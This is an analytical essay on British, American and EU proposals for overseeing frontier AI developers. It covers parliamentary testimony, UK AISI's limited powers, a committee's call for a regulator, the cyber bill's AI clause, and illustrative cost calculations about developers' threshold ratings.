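The House of Commons' cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Tom Duff Gordon, who runs OpenAI's policy work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said the company would immediately check any warning about a model from UK AISI or the British intelligence agencies MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, and give it the highest priority. If OpenAI controlled the model, it could pause its training or deployment, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith, Duff Gordon's counterpart at Anthropic, said his company would withdraw a model if any of these bodies presented convincing evidence that it was dangerous, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*.

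OpenAI made the weaker promise. It committed to looking into a warning, and described what it could do next rather than what it would do. That difference may be partly due to translation. Anthropic named an action, but only if it finds the evidence convincing.

Suppose, using invented figures, that UK AISI's evidence puts the chance that a model could help someone build a biological weapon at 30%, and that Anthropic accepts the estimate. If Anthropic has promised to withdraw models only when the chance is above 50%, it will keep selling this one without breaking its promise. A government that wanted to act at 10% would think this reckless, but no British law settles how much risk is acceptable. An intelligence agency might also have to withhold the part of its evidence that would persuade the company.

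The condition about control matters because, as both men pointed out, other firms sometimes run the developers' models on infrastructure that the developers don't fully control, so a developer may be unable to switch a model off. A developer can still change a model's rating, whoever is running it. TVN24 reports no promise from either company to do that, so the testimony is more about withdrawing and releasing models than about deciding whether they have crossed a threshold.

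Duff Gordon also cited the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that OpenAI takes safety seriously. "We found it didn't refuse enough," he told the MPs, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is decent evidence that OpenAI will give up a launch when its own tests go badly, but it doesn't show much about how the company would treat a government warning that its staff disagreed with.

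The companies disagreed about whether rules should be binding. Booth-Smith said that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting, and thought voluntary commitments were a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. When asked whether he supported a mandatory legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said the company's priority was standards. Rob Sherman of Meta welcomed Britain's existing sector-specific regulators. Infobae reported these exchanges in *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

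A company gives up very little by supporting binding rules in general, and a duty to report incidents would still leave developers to make every threshold decision. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI's support for binding rules has made it harder for them to oppose a British bill later.

### What officials concede

AI Minister Kanishka Narayan had defended the voluntary system to the same MPs on 8 July. He said that, as far as he knew, no country outside the United States had obtained early access to models through legislation, and that Britain had obtained it from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI by building an institute the companies found useful. He did not rule out a statute, but he wanted MPs to judge any new mechanism by whether it would preserve that access. The transcript is in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026),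 published under the committee's earlier name.

Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, questioned how good the access was. UK AISI had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and he said it had only interim results from a shortened testing period for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Narayan replied that the institute had carried out a fairly full set of evaluations and offered to send the committee the details.

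Maynard's point is further evidence that Anthropic had some government findings before it announced in June that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, although he didn't say whether the findings concerned biology. The short testing time also suggests that a legal right to receive a model would be much less useful without a minimum testing period.

Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous", because none of the companies is British. Within three months the White House had reportedly asked two of them to hold back their new models. So although his July evidence was a fair account of why the system had worked, it was a poor guide to whether it would last.

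When Maynard suggested that Britain couldn't stop a dangerous release, Narayan agreed that "We cannot stop those models". He added that nobody could stop the very capable models coming out of China either, so Britain had to prepare its infrastructure to withstand attacks. That is a good reason to spend money on defences, but a weaker one for leaving American developers' decisions alone. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, which is a useful amount of time to fix vulnerable software.

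By October officials were describing the limits of the institute's powers more bluntly. Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, told the committee that the institute could not prevent a company from publishing a model it considered dangerous. He said the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little is the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, which Infobae describes as the institute's parent department. She confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for the time being.

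UK AISI had written the same month that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. This fits de Zoete's evidence and probably reflects a real preference for remaining a testing body. But civil servants would be unlikely to ask publicly for powers that ministers had not decided to give them.

### The committee's case for a regulator

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, praises UK AISI's work but finds that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to new models before release nor "action when public and company safety assessments differ". It lists ten gaps in British safeguards. The first is that nobody has publicly defined which harms are unacceptable or set thresholds for the risks.

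The developers had told MPs they would not release unsafe models, but that commitment depends on each company's own definition of "unsafe". According to SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, the committee found that the companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them.

The committee wants ministers, who answer to Parliament, to decide what risks society should accept, and UK AISI to supply technical evidence. A new regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the limits. It could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session.

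Two of the proposed requirements would address weaknesses in the current agreements. Developers would have to reassess a system after a material change in its capabilities, safeguards or use, so they could not keep an old rating for a much stronger version of a model. Controls would also apply during development, when employees may already be using a model that no outside body has examined.

The hardest part of the committee's plan is the public definition of acceptable risk. A minister's definition would need as much interpretation as OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking does, but the plan would move that judgment from a company to people whom voters can remove.

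The government had not adopted the plan when the report came out. By convention it has two months to reply to a select committee, so its reply is due around mid-January 2027. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had already called for a single AI regulator in September, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. It also noted that existing regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block their release.

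### What should UK AISI become?

The Tony Blair Institute wants UK AISI to remain a trusted technical body. The best argument for this is that developers share sensitive material with testers they trust, as OpenAI did with its unreleased prototypes. If those testers could fine OpenAI, its lawyers would want to review everything before it was shared. A body that doesn't approve models also has no past approval to defend when a model turns out to be dangerous.

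This position is compatible with legislation. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow bill on frontier AI that would leave technical details such as thresholds, evaluation metrics and model access to expert authorities. Officials could then update a test that had become too easy without waiting for Parliament. The main weakness of relying on trust is that good relations between testers and developers could not prevent the White House's reported intervention in September.

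The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies data and AI, favours giving UK AISI a statutory right of access. Testers who are sure of receiving the next model can be more candid about this one. In the earlier invented example, a developer declined a test it valued at $6 million because it expected the test to cost it $10 million if the institute could publish the result. If the law required the test, the institute would get the model and keep its freedom to publish, and an adverse finding would lead the developer to declare the threshold reached without any official overruling it.

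However, the usefulness of a right of access depends on its wording. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) notes that a law would have to specify whether testers evaluate the base model alone or an agent with tools, credentials and network access. Otherwise, a company could comply by handing over the less capable of the two. The law could also hardly require the company's staff to disclose the weakness that worries them most.

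The separate regulator that the committee proposes would have the power to act, while protecting UK AISI's working relationships. But people with that power may not listen to the technical body. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department's export controls forced the model offline in June. CAISI's head was reportedly briefed on what the model could do, yet the evaluations appear to have had little influence on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. A British regulator might listen more, particularly if the law required it to publish its reasons whenever it departed from UK AISI's advice.

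Supporters of voluntary testing also have a serious case, because the tests go out of date quickly. UK AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, but two did. A law written around such a test would have been obsolete within the year, and a developer that passed the test could have claimed official approval. The American executive order of June disclaims any authority to license models, and Google DeepMind, which prefers standards, similarly wants to settle the methods before the obligations.

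Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed in July that a body funded by the industry and backed by the US government test models for up to 30 days before release. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, but once the tests had proved robust, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the American market, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Larter's reluctance in October therefore doesn't mean that Google DeepMind opposes compulsory testing everywhere. The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed Hassabis's plan.

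Voluntary testing also looks less voluntary when the same government has used export controls to force a company to act. Under a testing law, a developer would at least know the rules in advance, unlike Anthropic in June.

### Obtaining a model and overruling its developer

With the power to obtain a model, an institute could test the right version for long enough and tell the developer what it found, but the developer would still decide whether the model had crossed a threshold. Such a power would have helped with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which UK AISI received late, and in principle with Claude Mythos 5.1, which it did not receive before launch.

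A power to overrule a developer would matter if the institute and the developer both had the evidence and disagreed about it. There is no publicly known case of a developer releasing a model after an institute told it the model was too dangerous to release. Such a case could have been kept confidential, but for now the argument for this power rests mainly on what more capable models might do.

A regulator could also stop a release without changing the developer's capability rating. In June, the Trump administration limited GPT-5.6 while OpenAI's rating for hacking remained at High. If regulators can act on their own assessment, the developer's rating becomes one piece of evidence among several, and it may matter less whether anyone can change it.

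A badly designed law could make developers' ratings less honest. In the earlier example, declaring a threshold reached cost the developer $20 million. Ignoring a finding that the institute could publish had an expected cost of $56 million (a 28% chance of losing $200 million), so the developer declared. If declaring also triggered a compulsory review, and the delay cost another $40 million, declaring would cost $60 million and the developer would stay silent. A $100 million fine for a false rating, payable if the finding became public, would raise the expected cost of silence to $84 million, and the developer would declare again. Lawmakers could avoid much of this problem by making the review depend on an independent test instead of the company's own rating.

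### The clause in the cyber bill

Britain's most immediate proposal is in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules protecting essential services such as energy, water and healthcare. By September the bill had reached its report stage in the House of Lords, one of the last chances to amend it, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment about AI-enabled cyber risks. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government deal with AI cyber incidents and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation are due to follow.

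Elle Smith, a critic of the clause, thinks it goes much further. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) writes that ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models, and impose sanctions if they refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model.

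If Smith is right, the clause would give the British government its first legal power to require tests of a frontier model. A compulsory test might reveal a hacking ability that the developer had missed, and the developer might then raise the model's rating. Neither description mentions a power to change the rating directly. Because the clause is about cybersecurity, it would probably have little effect on a disputed decision about biological weapons. Much would depend on the secondary legislation, which would determine details such as whether UK AISI or another body carried out the tests.

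Smith's main objection is that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could lose prompt access to them. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. Britain had no law on frontier AI, so such a law can't explain its 7%. The gap of four percentage points between Britain and the EU is a better, though still rough, indication of how many more releases developers might delay or withhold under stricter rules.

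Enforcement against foreign companies would also be awkward. If the clause had been law in September, Anthropic might have faced a British demand for a model that the White House wanted it to withhold. A company in that position would probably obey the US government, because it is based in the United States and officials there can threaten criminal penalties.

Members of the Lords wanted to go further. Lord Tarassenko proposed three amendments on statutory powers for UK AISI, and Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, according to Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK*. The government was resisting a single regulator. Lord Clement-Jones proposed letting the state order the emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model, but the government rejected his proposal on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in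 Britain wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026).

A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The positions are compatible if ministers want to block access to a dangerous model in Britain without claiming to shut it down everywhere. But the spokesperson's argument about other countries would apply to that plan too.

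### The Prime Minister's plans

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI systems might soon improve themselves with little or no human involvement. He announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and called for an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. One of his four proposed "guardrails" is that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage their risks.

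The plans contain no new power over a developer's decision. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The Budget provided £500 million for purposes including frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is unclear how much will pay for testing. UK AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami. If developers adopted common standards for rating their models, these could influence their decisions about capability thresholds more than another request for transparency would.

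The same announcement said the government "will pass" the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and table a further amendment to it, so the bill was not yet law at the start of December.

### American proposals and the European comparison

American developers disagree about who should have final authority. In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with statutory power to block unsafe models. Anthropic has also drafted a federal bill. Amodei's proposal would let officials stop a release even if the developer insisted its model was below every threshold. Hassabis's plan could have the same result once the tests became compulsory, but the industry would fund the body that set them.

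The US government's task force has asked for less. On 9 October it demanded incident reports, from which officials would learn what a model had done when something went wrong. A serious incident might lead a developer to reconsider a rating, but a duty to report it would not give CAISI access to the model or a say in the rating.

| Proposal | Position at the start of December 2026 | Would officials get the model? | Could they overrule the developer? |
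|---|---|---|---|
| October clause in the UK cyber bill | Bill not yet passed | Yes, on Smith's reading | They could impose sanctions for refusing a test; no reported power over ratings |
| Burnham's plans | Announced 30 November | Only if the developer agrees | No |
| The Commons committee's AI Safety and Security Bill | Recommended; government reply due about January 2027 | Yes | Yes, a regulator could delay or prohibit a release |
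| Hassabis's standards body | Proposed in July | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Yes, once a model had to pass the tests |
| Amodei's federal agency | Proposed in June | Presumably, since it would have to judge safety | Yes, it could block a model |
| US task force's demand | Issued 9 October | No, incident reports only | No |

The European Union already has both kinds of power. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to source code if necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

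Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers define their own risk levels, and the Commission does not rewrite the ratings they give their models. The Commission's strongest power is over whether a model stays on the European market, so it has less influence over a model that a developer keeps in the United States, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1.
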